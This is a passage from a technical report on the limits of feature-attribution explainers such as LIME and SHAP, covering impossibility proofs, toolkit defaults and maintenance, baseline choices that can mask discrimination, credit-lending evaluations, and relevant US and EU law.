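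A model with one feature shows the conflict. Suppose it accepts people whose value is either 0 or below or 10 or above, and nobody can change their value by more than 5. Someone at 4.9 can succeed only by going down, so the attribution has to point down. Someone at 5.1 can succeed only by going up, so it has to point up. Someone at exactly 5 can succeed by going either way. If the attribution changes gradually between 4.9 and 5.1, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a person at that point gets no advice even though they could succeed by moving.

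Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and their proof also covers counterfactual explanations. A regulator who required identical advice for similar applicants could therefore make the advice worse for some of them. One way around the problem is to return a set of attributions, so that an applicant with two options learns about both.

### Credit for irrelevant features

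*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. The definition uses the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or has no debt. An applicant with both a guarantor and debt is approved. The guarantor alone guarantees this, so the guarantor is relevant and the debt is irrelevant. If all four combinations of guarantor and debt are equally common, Shapley values use these approval rates:

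| What is known | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Has a guarantor | 1 |
| Has debt | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning about the guarantor adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.375. Learning about the debt subtracts 0.25 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is −0.125, even though the debt is an irrelevant feature.

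Huang and Marques-Silva show a worse failure, in which a relevant feature gets an attribution of zero and an irrelevant one does not. Suppose a bank's model assigns customers to products numbered 0, 1 and 4. Everyone with a guarantor gets product 1. People without a guarantor get product 0 if they have debt and product 4 if they don't. For a customer with a guarantor and debt, the guarantor alone determines the product. The average product number is 1.5 when nothing is known about this customer, 1 when only the guarantor is known, 0.5 when only the debt is known, and 1 when both are known. The guarantor lowers the average by 0.5 if it is considered first and raises it by 0.5 if it is considered second, so its attribution, the average of these two changes, is 0. The debt's attribution is −0.5.

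This example averages product numbers, which are only labels and shouldn't be averaged. If the model instead outputs 1 for product 1 and 0 for any other product, the guarantor gets 0.5 and the debt gets 0, as the logical standard requires. But changing the labels doesn't solve the problem in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can still rank above relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

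Defenders of SHAP can also question whether logical relevance is the right standard. In the loan example, debt lowers the chance of approval among people whose guarantor status is unknown, and the attribution of −0.125 reflects that. Logical relevance ignores this effect because it considers only which feature values guarantee the outcome. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their argument answers the charge that SHAP's attribution is miscalculated, but a loan officer may still read a nonzero attribution as a reason for this applicant's result.

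*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem with Shapley values to the groups of features they average over. Any group of players may form in a game, but the paper argues that an explanation should exclude some sets of features. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative measure that respects feature relevance. They expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees.

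One way to correct the Shapley calculation is to let $v(S)$ be 1 if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, the guarantor then gets 1 and the debt gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it to $S$ never changes whether $S$ guarantees the prediction.

However, someone has to verify the guarantees. This is practical for a small tree with visible rules, but an outsider who can only query a large model cannot try every possible record. Guarantees also cover impossible records unless someone excludes them, so a group of features might fail the test only because the model would treat a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience differently.

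*Explainability is NOT a Game* concludes that any tool based on these Shapley values is "fundamentally flawed". The proofs show only that the values can rank features wrongly by the standard of logical relevance. They don't establish how often this happens for ordinary models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of the affected functions for further research.

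A feature can also be irrelevant in the sense that it has no statistical association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which are irrelevant in this sense but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference and a second records only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the readings are 7 and 2, the prediction is 5, and with a baseline of zero the Shapley values are 7 and −2. The second sensor gets a nonzero value although its reading alone carries no information about the signal.

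According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods assign importance to suppressors. This is correct for a developer, since the model uses the second sensor and would do worse without it. But a doctor would be wrong to take the attribution as evidence that the feature is linked to a disease.

### One ranking for many models

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint dated 22 May 2026 by three independent researchers, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, and it names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. Its central claim is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the attributions of the model in question, a stable one is the same for every model that training might produce, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. This sense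 of "complete" is unrelated to the rule that attributions add up.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two features ahead, and if it is also stable, it must keep that order for both models. But one of the models relies more on the lower-ranked feature, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

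This argument is valid, but it assumes most of what it concludes. The theorem needs only one model of each kind, so it would hold even if the order changed once in a million retrainings. The preprint also makes the stronger claim that ranking two correlated features is "literally a coin flip". That is true only if the features are interchangeable in the data and training treats them alike. Two sensors measuring the same temperature might meet these conditions. The preprint's example is annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are correlated but mean different things and may not predict default equally well.

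The preprint also reports unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. It counts a pair of features as unstable if their order flipped at least 10 percent of the time. This suggests the problem is common, but the exact share is uncertain, partly because the preprint gives the survey's chance of detecting a 10 percent flip rate as 32 percent in one place and about 60 percent in another.

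Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies that each step follows from the previous ones. The formal version contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, although the central theorem needs only the assumption about opposite orders. The check exposed two contradictions in the original axioms, but Lean can't establish that the axioms describe real models.

For boosted trees, the axioms imply that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model should split on the favoured one 5.26 times as often as on the other. In the preprint's tests with trees of four different depths, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.49. At a correlation of 0.3, the predicted ratio was 1.10, but the deepest trees had a ratio of 2.23. The preprint therefore describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

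The theorem is also a weak objection to auditing a single deployed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* claims that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are provably unreliable when features are correlated, because retraining can change the result. But a lender makes its decisions with a particular model, and an auditor who calculates exact Shapley values for that model will get the same answer every time. The instability becomes a problem if the lender retrains the model, or if someone presents the feature ranking as a fact about borrowers in general.

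The preprint proposes training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP attributions, and reports that this reduces the rate of flipped rankings to below 1 percent. Interchangeable features are then roughly tied. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what such models tend to rely on, but it can mislead a rejected applicant, because the model that rejected her may have relied almost entirely on one of two tied features.

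## What the toolkits offered and warned about (2018–2026)

Toolkit developers kept offering LIME and SHAP after 2020, and Meta added both to its Captum library nine months after Slack and colleagues presented the scaffolding attack. The developers told users different things about the methods. Google warned that attributions alone can't establish fairness and that people can attack them. Amazon warned mainly about the choice of baseline, and one of the baselines it suggested would hide discrimination in an audit. In 2026 Google set a closing date for its explanation service and Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its own, but both pointed users to the open-source SHAP package as a replacement.

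### What each toolkit contains

The original LIME and SHAP packages are free and open source. The SHAP package includes KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and explainers for neural networks. According to the package description, one of the neural network explainers, DeepExplainer, adapts DeepLIFT to average over many background samples instead of using one reference input.

IBM's AI Explainability 360 began with eight explainers. Its developers added LIME and SHAP in version 0.2.0, according to *Releases*, the change log from Trusted-AI, the group that hosts the toolkit. *AI Explainability 360*, the paper that describes the toolkit, lists the two first among its ten algorithms.

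The techniques listed for Microsoft's InterpretML on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, include LIME, KernelSHAP and five kinds of model that people can read directly. One of these models is the explainable boosting machine, which predicts mainly by adding up a separate learned curve for each feature. A related package, Interpret-Community, wraps SHAP's explainer for trees and describes a whole model by combining the explanations of single predictions, according to its documentation page *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*.

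Captum explains models built with PyTorch, a popular system for training neural networks. Its first release, in October 2019, offered gradient-based methods. The developers added LIME and KernelSHAP in November 2020. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, they later extended Shapley and gradient-based methods to language models, so that a user can ask which parts of a prompt influenced the response.

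The two cloud services offered fewer methods. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify uses KernelSHAP, according to the AWS reference page *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig*. Google's Vertex Explainable AI offers three methods. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends sampled Shapley for models without usable gradients, such as ensembles that contain decision trees, integrated gradients for neural networks, and XRAI for ordinary photographs. Sampled Shapley estimates Shapley values from a random selection of feature orders. XRAI divides the picture into small regions, adds up integrated gradients within each region and ranks the regions. It uses both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone gives every black pixel an attribution of zero.

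| Toolkit | Post-hoc explainers discussed here | Status |
|---|---|---|
| lime | LIME | Last code change recorded by May 2025: 25 July 2024 |
| SHAP | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, versions for neural networks | Version 0.52.0, 28 May 2026 |
| AI Explainability 360 (IBM) | LIME, SHAP | Version 0.3.0 |
| InterpretML (Microsoft) | LIME, KernelSHAP | Version 0.7.7, 14 March 2026 |
| Captum (Meta) | Gradient-based methods, LIME, KernelSHAP | Version 0.9.0, 17 April 2026 |
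| SageMaker Clarify (Amazon) | KernelSHAP | Closed to new customers from 30 July 2026 |
| Vertex Explainable AI (Google) | Sampled Shapley, integrated gradients, XRAI | Shuts down 16 March 2027 |

Some of the toolkits in the table rely on the same code, so the table does not show seven independent decisions in favour of these methods. IBM's toolkit took its code for LIME and SHAP from the methods' own authors, and Clarify runs on the SHAP package. InterpretML also depends on that package, and its developers had to adapt their code when SHAP 0.45.0 changed the format of its results, according to InterpretML's *Releases*. A flaw or a questionable default in SHAP can therefore reach people who have never installed it themselves.

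### Who maintains SHAP and LIME

SHAP went almost 13 months without a release, from June 2022 to July 2023. During that time a programmer with the username dsgibbons ran a community fork, a separate copy of the code that volunteers could repair. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) describe how version 0.42.0 merged the volunteers' work back into the main package. In March 2024 the developers were still asking for more maintainers.

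The package has since become active again. The developers released versions in November 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and the last included work by more than 30 first-time contributors. Most of the changes since 2023 fix bugs, improve charts or keep SHAP working with new versions of other software, so they are little evidence of whether the maintainers consider the explanations reliable.

LIME has had much less attention. A snapshot of Ribeiro's repository on ecosyste.ms from 28 May 2025 shows no code changes since 25 July 2024 and 124 open issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes. Ribeiro had not archived the repository, so it could still accept new work. Captum has its own version of LIME, and researchers have published many variants, so the method's future does not depend entirely on the original package.

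The snapshot also shows 11,890 stars, which are bookmarks, and 1,837 copies made by other programmers. These figures show that LIME attracted a lot of interest, but not how many people still use it. Download counts would not measure current use well either, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they test software.

Whether a toolkit keeps a method can depend on maintenance. InterpretML's developers removed a rule-list model from their documentation because the package behind it no longer seemed to have active maintainers. Their release of 14 March 2026, listed in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), removed several pieces of supporting software but no explainers.

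### How the defaults fill in absent features

SHAP's documentation says that KernelSHAP can use the whole training set as background data for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a summary made with k-means, which groups similar records and represents each group by its centre. Both save a lot of computing time, but Slack and colleagues found that their attack worked better when SHAP used a single baseline of zeros, so the setting that needs the least computation can also be the easiest to fool.

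TreeSHAP lets the user choose between the interventional rule and one called tree path dependent, which needs no separate background data. Under this second rule, when a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the number of training records that took it.

In an earlier version of SHAP's documentation, the default was the interventional rule if the user supplied background data and the path-dependent rule otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) confirms that practitioners who supply a reference dataset get the interventional rule. The current documentation lists the default as "auto".

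In a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, one of SHAP's authors confirmed that the package perturbs features interventionally by default and cited Janzing and colleagues' paper in support. He described a trade-off between being "true to the data", which avoids impossible inputs, and being "true to the model", which avoids crediting a feature for the influence of another that is correlated with it. The default therefore follows Janzing's side of the dispute with Frye. The author's reason for it applies to models with honest owners, but it does not answer the objection that a dishonest owner can recognise the impossible inputs.

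LIME's main default sets the size of the neighbourhood rather than a baseline. In an early version, listed in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lime*, Ribeiro made the default width grow with the number of columns in the training data. This spares users a difficult choice, but adding columns to a dataset can then change the size of the neighbourhood around the applicant's record, which can change the attributions, as the earlier examples showed.

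In an example from Captum's developers, the user supplies both the input and the baseline for a language-model explanation. The input describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and asks the model to complete a sentence about "his" interests. The baseline describes Sarah, a doctor in Seattle, Washington, and uses "her". The name, city, state, job and pronoun count as five separate features.

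Five features give 32 combinations, but only 8 of them keep each city with its own state and each name with its original pronoun. One of the other 24 places Dave in Seattle, Florida, and gives him a female pronoun. Captum's Shapley method samples from these combinations to calculate attributions, so even the official example relies on text that would rarely occur in ordinary use. A user could avoid the mismatched places by treating "Palm Coast, FL" as one feature, but the explanation could then no longer separate the city's effect from the state's.

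### A baseline that hides discrimination

AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* tells Clarify users that different baselines will give different explanations of the same prediction, and calls the choice of baseline "crucial". If a customer runs an analysis without supplying a baseline, Clarify calculates one by grouping similar records in the input data. Customers who want explanations from a live model have to supply their own.

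AWS suggests two kinds of baseline, using college admissions as an example. The first is an average applicant, with the mean or median for each numerical column and the most common value for each categorical column. This record may not resemble any real applicant, because the most common values may never occur together. The second is drawn from applicants with a similar demographic background. AWS says users can match the baseline's demographic attributes to the applicant's to concentrate on the other features.

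This is reasonable if an admissions office wants to know what a rejected applicant could have done differently. But it has the same problem as the earlier example, in which a lender compares a rejected woman only with other women and sex gets an attribution of zero however strongly the model relies on it.

AWS does not mention this consequence in its advice on baselines. A bank that followed the advice could therefore give a regulator a misleading explanation without changing its model or data, or knowing that it had hidden anything. The numbers would be correct for the bank's comparison. The regulator would need to see the baseline and know why it matters to notice the problem.

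### What changed after the attack

In August 2020, six months after Slack and colleagues presented their attack, SHAP's developers added the Partition masker, which hides or restores groups of closely related features together. They said it would stop "unrealistic" inputs from inappropriately influencing the prediction. It is the closest thing to a defence in the release notes, although the developers don't connect it to the attack there.

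If the user groups age with years in work, SHAP can replace both values with another person's when it measures the group's effect. This avoids creating a record of a 19-year-old with 25 years of experience. But to give age and work history separate attributions, SHAP must at some point change one without the other, so impossible records become less common but do not disappear. The option also depends on how well the features are grouped, and it is one of several that SHAP offers for hiding features.

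Toolkits also contain automatic checks on explanations. From November 2019, SHAP's developers added tests to check that the attributions from TreeSHAP and DeepExplainer add up as completeness requires. A year later, the Captum release that introduced LIME and KernelSHAP also added two measures intended to estimate how trustworthy an explanation is. One is infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues later examined. The other, Sensitivity-Max, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly, much like the stability test that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used.

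These checks can catch bad calculations and unstable explanations, but a wrapped model can pass them. In the earlier worked example, race alone decided the first person's score, yet the Shapley values gave all the credit to $c$. Those values satisfy completeness. They also predict the model's output exactly on all eight combinations of that person's values with the baseline's, so infidelity measured on those combinations is zero. Sensitivity-Max can also be low, because a wrapped model can produce the same decoy explanation for many neighbouring people. A user who relied on these good results would be more confident in the false conclusion that race did not affect the person's score.

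SHAP's developers have also made it slightly easier to see which background data an explanation uses. SHAP sometimes uses only a sample of the records the user supplies. Since a release in May 2026, it has logged a message when this happens, but Python hides messages of that importance by default. The same release fixed a warning about large datasets that previously could never appear because the code containing it could not run.

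Neither SHAP's release notes nor those for Captum versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.0 mention Slack and colleagues' attack or Krishna and colleagues' study of disagreement. Release notes mainly list software changes, so this does not show that the developers were unaware of the research. But someone who followed only the notes would have learned about new chart types and supported Python versions, but not that a biased model could produce a reassuring explanation.

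### What Google and Amazon told users

Google gave the clearest warnings. In *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, it wrote, "Attributions alone can't tell if your model is fair, unbiased, or of sound quality." It told users to examine their training data and the model's results as well. It also warned that attributions may change significantly with the baseline and could change "dramatically" if the user asked for a more precise calculation.

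The last warning matters because a user may treat the first result as final. Averaging over more orders makes sampled Shapley more precise, and taking more steps between the baseline and the input does the same for integrated gradients. If the attributions change a lot after such an increase, the earlier ones were poor estimates. A user should therefore increase the number of orders or steps until the attributions stabilize, as Krishna and colleagues did before they compared explainers.

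In its introduction to the service, Google Cloud also warned that attributions "are subject to similar adversarial attacks as inferences in complex models". This describes the attacks by Ghorbani and Dombrowski well, since they made small changes to a picture to change its explanation. It fits the scaffolding attack less well, because in that attack the owner tampers with the model, not the applicant's record. A reader who responded to Google's warning by protecting the inputs from tampering could still trust a wrapped model.

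Google Cloud also told users that an attribution can tell them whether the model relies on a feature. This is too strong, because in the worked example the model used race to score a real person and the attribution for race was zero. A zero can also mislead when nobody is being dishonest, as with the model $4x(1-x)$.

Google did not warn in its list of limitations that two explainers may explain the same prediction in opposite ways. Its advice on choosing a method is based on the type of model and how much computation each method needs, not on what the user wants to find out. Someone with a neural network would choose integrated gradients because it is efficient, and might never learn that another method ranks the features differently.

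AWS's *Model Explainability* describes a narrower purpose for Clarify's explanations, which is to help developers and others inside an organisation understand and debug models. These people mostly want to find a model's faults, so deliberate deception is less of a danger. But when AWS closed the service to new customers, it advised existing customers to keep their SHAP results if they needed them for "regulatory audit trails". AWS evidently expected some explanations made for internal use to reach outsiders.

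Clarify measured bias separately from SHAP, with one set of measures based on the labels in the training data and another based on the model's predictions for each group. The second set would have exposed Slack and colleagues' wrapped COMPAS models, because the gap between black and other defendants appears in the predictions even if the explanation looks harmless. Anyone who replaces Clarify with the SHAP package alone will lose these measures, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* explains how to calculate them with ordinary data-analysis software.

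### Keeping a method or recommending it

It is only partly true that toolkits kept these methods despite the results. A library can include a method so that researchers can compare it with others, without advising anyone to use it for loans or bail. InterpretML's developers even favour an alternative. On the project's website, they promise "lossless explanations" from readable models but not from LIME and SHAP, which they present as tools for analysing models that are hard to understand. IBM's toolkit has become more modular. Trusted-AI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* shows users how to install only the algorithms they choose, so they can leave out LIME and SHAP.

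Amazon and Google did more than keep the methods when they wound down their services. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 "after careful consideration" and gave no more specific reason. Existing customers could continue using it, but AWS planned no new features. It told customers who wanted to replace Clarify's explanations to install SHAP, which it called "the same engine", and said that using the package directly would give them more flexibility. It does, but that flexibility also lets them choose the background data and settings that produce the most convenient explanation.

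Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will switch it off a year later. Google gave no reason, so the closure is not evidence that it had lost confidence in feature attribution. Its notice suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. Vertex had never listed LIME among its attribution methods, and LIME was the explainer that Slack and colleagues had fooled most completely in an attack published six years earlier. The notice omits Google's earlier warnings about fairness and adversarial attacks, so a customer who goes straight from it to the open-source packages may never see them.

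## Why the toolkits kept them

No vendor has explained why it kept LIME and SHAP after 2020, so every proposed reason is partly an inference. The best-supported reason is that most users were engineers checking their own models, who had no motive to fool the explainer. There is also good evidence that the methods were easy to add to existing work, and that SHAP, but not LIME, did well in a large test on credit decisions. Legal duties and the tools' popularity probably helped, but the evidence is less direct. The claim that users had no accurate alternative has the weakest support.

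### Engineers checking their own models

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explainers. The other 30 or so, from companies, universities and non-profits, described explainers in use.

In this second group, feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution. The explanations' readers were mostly engineers and researchers, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Most organisations used explanations only internally, to debug a model or check it before release. One company, for example, used gradient-based maps to check software that reads drivers' facial expressions. The maps showed that its detector for raised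 cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

The scaffolding attack hardly matters for this kind of work, because engineers have no reason to hide their models' faults from themselves. Bhatt and colleagues did their interviews before Slack and colleagues presented the attack, so the interviews can't show whether practice changed afterwards. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024) suggests that it changed little. Its 14 practitioners, from 11 companies, often used SHAP and LIME to understand how their models worked, and typically used tailored approaches for particular audiences. Neither study used a random sample. Most organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and 14 people are too few to represent a profession. But the two studies agree about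 the main use, despite being five years apart.

Disagreement between explainers affects honest users too. One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that a model with 60 features might do equally well with five. If LIME and SHAP rank different features in the top five, the features someone keeps will depend on which tool they ran. They can at least check their choice by retraining the model on those five features and measuring its accuracy.

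A risk analyst judging whether a model's reasons are sensible has no such test. At a firm that explains credit models for financial institutions, analysts review Shapley values before launch to check that the model uses the features a person would use. The firm found that LIME gave explanations that clashed with human intuition. Organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a good explanation, which favours whichever explainer looks most plausible.

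In three of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, organisations judged explanations by completeness. This standard is more formal, but it doesn't resolve disagreements either, because Shapley values satisfy it with any baseline.

### Low cost and little disruption

Engineers can add LIME or SHAP without changing how they build models. The firm that explains credit models let its clients' data scientists train a model to whatever accuracy they wanted, then generated Shapley values for the finished model. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that approximate Shapley methods were simple to deploy.

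Other kinds of explanation were harder to use. An insurance company tried influence functions to show customers which past drivers had most affected their price. The calculation was too slow to be practical, and when the company let it run anyway, many of the influential drivers were outliers who affected everyone's prediction. Counterfactual explanations were popular in principle because customers could easily understand them, but the suggested changes were sometimes impossible to make.

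SHAP's speed is most useful for models built from decision trees, which are common in work with tabular data. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and InterpretML. They chose LightGBM, a widely used program for building tree models, partly because the SHAP package has a highly optimised routine for explaining them. They would have preferred to use SHAP on the same additive model that InterpretML had trained, but computing the explanations was not feasible. SHAP can in principle explain any model, but the computation it needs depends heavily on the model. A research scientist also told Bhatt and colleagues that methods designed for any model were "likely overkill" for some traditional ones, because they can require a lot of computation and approximate the model poorly.

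Keeping LIME and SHAP takes toolkit developers little work, since several toolkits rely on code that other people maintain. Removing either method would also break programs that already use it. This may explain why LIME survived better than any evidence of its quality does, but it is a guess about the developers' motives, because none has published an account of what keeping or removing the methods would involve.

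### How the tools did on credit decisions

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, worked with two Stanford professors to test explanation tools in lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used records from a national credit bureau to train models that predict credit card default within 24 months. Two fairly simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, both had 44 features. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, had 652.

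The researchers took 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would have rejected and asked companies that sell explanation tools to name four features behind each rejection. They chose four because rejection notices in the United States typically give about that many reasons. All five companies that took part used SHAP or LIME. The researchers added four versions of their own, made with open-source packages.

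Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejections, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features. If those features drove the rejection, the model should usually reject the other applicant too. In the second, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the model would now accept the applicant. They ran both tests on randomly chosen features for comparison.

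| | SHAP, features that raised risk most | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: accepted after the change (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: accepted after the change (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

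On the complex models, SHAP did very well on the first test, and LIME did little better than chance on either test. LIME did better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the second test. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME fits a linear approximation. If so, LIME works best where it is least needed, since people can read a logistic regression's coefficients directly.

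The results also depended on whether a tool took account of an attribution's sign. The four SHAP tools in the table picked the features that raised an applicant's predicted risk most. Two other SHAP tools picked the largest attributions in either direction, so a long record of prompt payment could appear among the reasons for a rejection. These two did worse on the complex models. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which may explain part but not all of LIME's poor result. Even with the best LIME tool, the model accepted 20 percent of the similar applicants, versus 6 percent with the worst of the four SHAP tools.

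The tools often disagreed despite their good results. On the complex models, pairs of those four SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of the four features each selected, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Random choices from 652 features would share about 0.02, so the SHAP tools agreed far more than chance. Still, an applicant could get mostly different reasons from two companies that applied the same method to the same model.

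Blattner and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement among the better tools comes from selecting different but closely related features, such as mortgage payments 30 days late and mortgage payments 60 days late. Their figures only partly support this. Sorting the features into 14 groups by description, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the average overlap from 1.8 to 2.25. It reached 3.1 only with four broad groups based mainly on loan type, and with so few groups many matches would occur by chance.

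Another weakness of the first test is that it rewards any feature that predicts rejection, even if the model ignores that feature and relies on a closely correlated one. The second test offers some protection against this. For all four of the better SHAP tools, changing the named features lowered the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did. Neither test involved deception, because the researchers had built the models or received them from cooperating companies.

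Even the best explanations had limited practical value for applicants. Changing the four features identified by the most successful tool was enough to get only 15 percent of rejected applicants accepted by a complex model. One reason is that each feature has little effect in a model with hundreds of them. Many applicants were also far from the approval threshold.

Lenders face a similar problem when they try to make a model fairer. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of the gap between minority applicants and others. When the researchers dropped a few of those features, as the companies recommended, the model did not become significantly fairer and was much worse at predicting default. Automated searches for fairer models did better.

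These results give a lender good reason to use SHAP to find the main features behind a rejection, if someone has set it up honestly and carefully. They give much less reason to use LIME on a complex model. They also can't be why developers first added the methods to toolkits, because the study first appeared in April 2022 and Meta had added both to Captum in 2020. At most, good results like these may have encouraged developers to keep SHAP.

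### What the law requires

Lenders in the United States need some way to explain their decisions because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require them to give applicants they refuse the principal reasons. As Blattner and colleagues point out, the regulations do not prescribe a method for finding these reasons. Official guidance allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants, or to use other methods that produce similar results.

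In SHAP's terms, the guidance lets the lender choose the baseline, and this choice can change the main reason. Suppose applicants lose 10 points for each late payment and 3 points for each 10 percent of their credit limit in use. One applicant has two late payments and uses 90 percent of her limit. People who just passed average 1.5 late payments, all applicants average 0.5, and both groups use half their limit. Compared with people who just passed, she loses 5 points for late payments and 12 for credit use, so credit use is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she loses 15 and 12, so the main reason is late payments.

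The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Blattner and colleagues, the bureau reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of the method they use to produce reasons for their decisions, especially if it only approximates the model. The bureau did not say how to do this or endorse any method.

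The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with another about the sample forms lenders use for rejection notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau holds that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). Lenders must still give their principal reasons because the statutes require it, but the withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit reminder to check that an explainer is accurate.

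European law also requires explanations without naming a method. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice applied this right to someone who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does this more directly than a list of SHAP values.

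Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, whose provisions take effect in stages, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article does not require SHAP, LIME or any other particular technique.

In 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which supports cooperation among central banks, published *Managing explanations*. The paper warns that existing explainability techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It also suggests, as advice rather than law, that financial authorities might accept models that are harder to explain if they perform better and banks have adequate safeguards.

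Legal demand is therefore a plausible reason for toolkits to offer some kind of explanation, but not for them to choose SHAP or LIME. The best evidence of a connection is that all five companies in the FinRegLab test used one of the two to find reasons for rejection. Data scientists who spoke to Bhatt and colleagues also expected explanations to help with regulation and internal audits, but most organisations in that study weren't showing explanations to the people affected. Laws about credit decisions can't explain why a toolkit for image or language models includes these methods.

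### Trust in popular tools

Some data scientists trust SHAP because it is widely used, and that trust may help keep it in use. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted examples of those problems in US census records and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine the data and a model trained on it. Five used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model, and six used InterpretML's readable additive model.

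For one planted fault, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average, for a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the model learned to link being 38 with a high income. Only 4 of the 11 participants showed any suspicion of this, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

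Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. People who reason this way treat a method's presence in a toolkit as evidence that it works, which creates more demand for it even if it doesn't work. Similarly, participants in Krishna and colleagues' study preferred KernelSHAP and often cited familiarity.

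Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. The rearranged charts lowered participants' confidence in the model, but didn't significantly change their confidence in the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready to some degree, often relying on intuition or the accuracy figures. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

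The survey is good evidence that users may fail to notice a bad explanation. It is weaker evidence about what they would do at work, because participants saw prepared results and could not explore the data. Neither study shows that overconfidence influenced a vendor. A developer has a reason to keep a method that many people use, but can't tell from the number of users how many of them understand it.

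### Whether readable models could replace them

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use post-hoc explainers for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the person affected may be one of them. Rudin also argued that for tabular data with meaningful features, a readable model can often be about as accurate as a black box. A lender could then give the actual reasons for a decision instead of an approximation.

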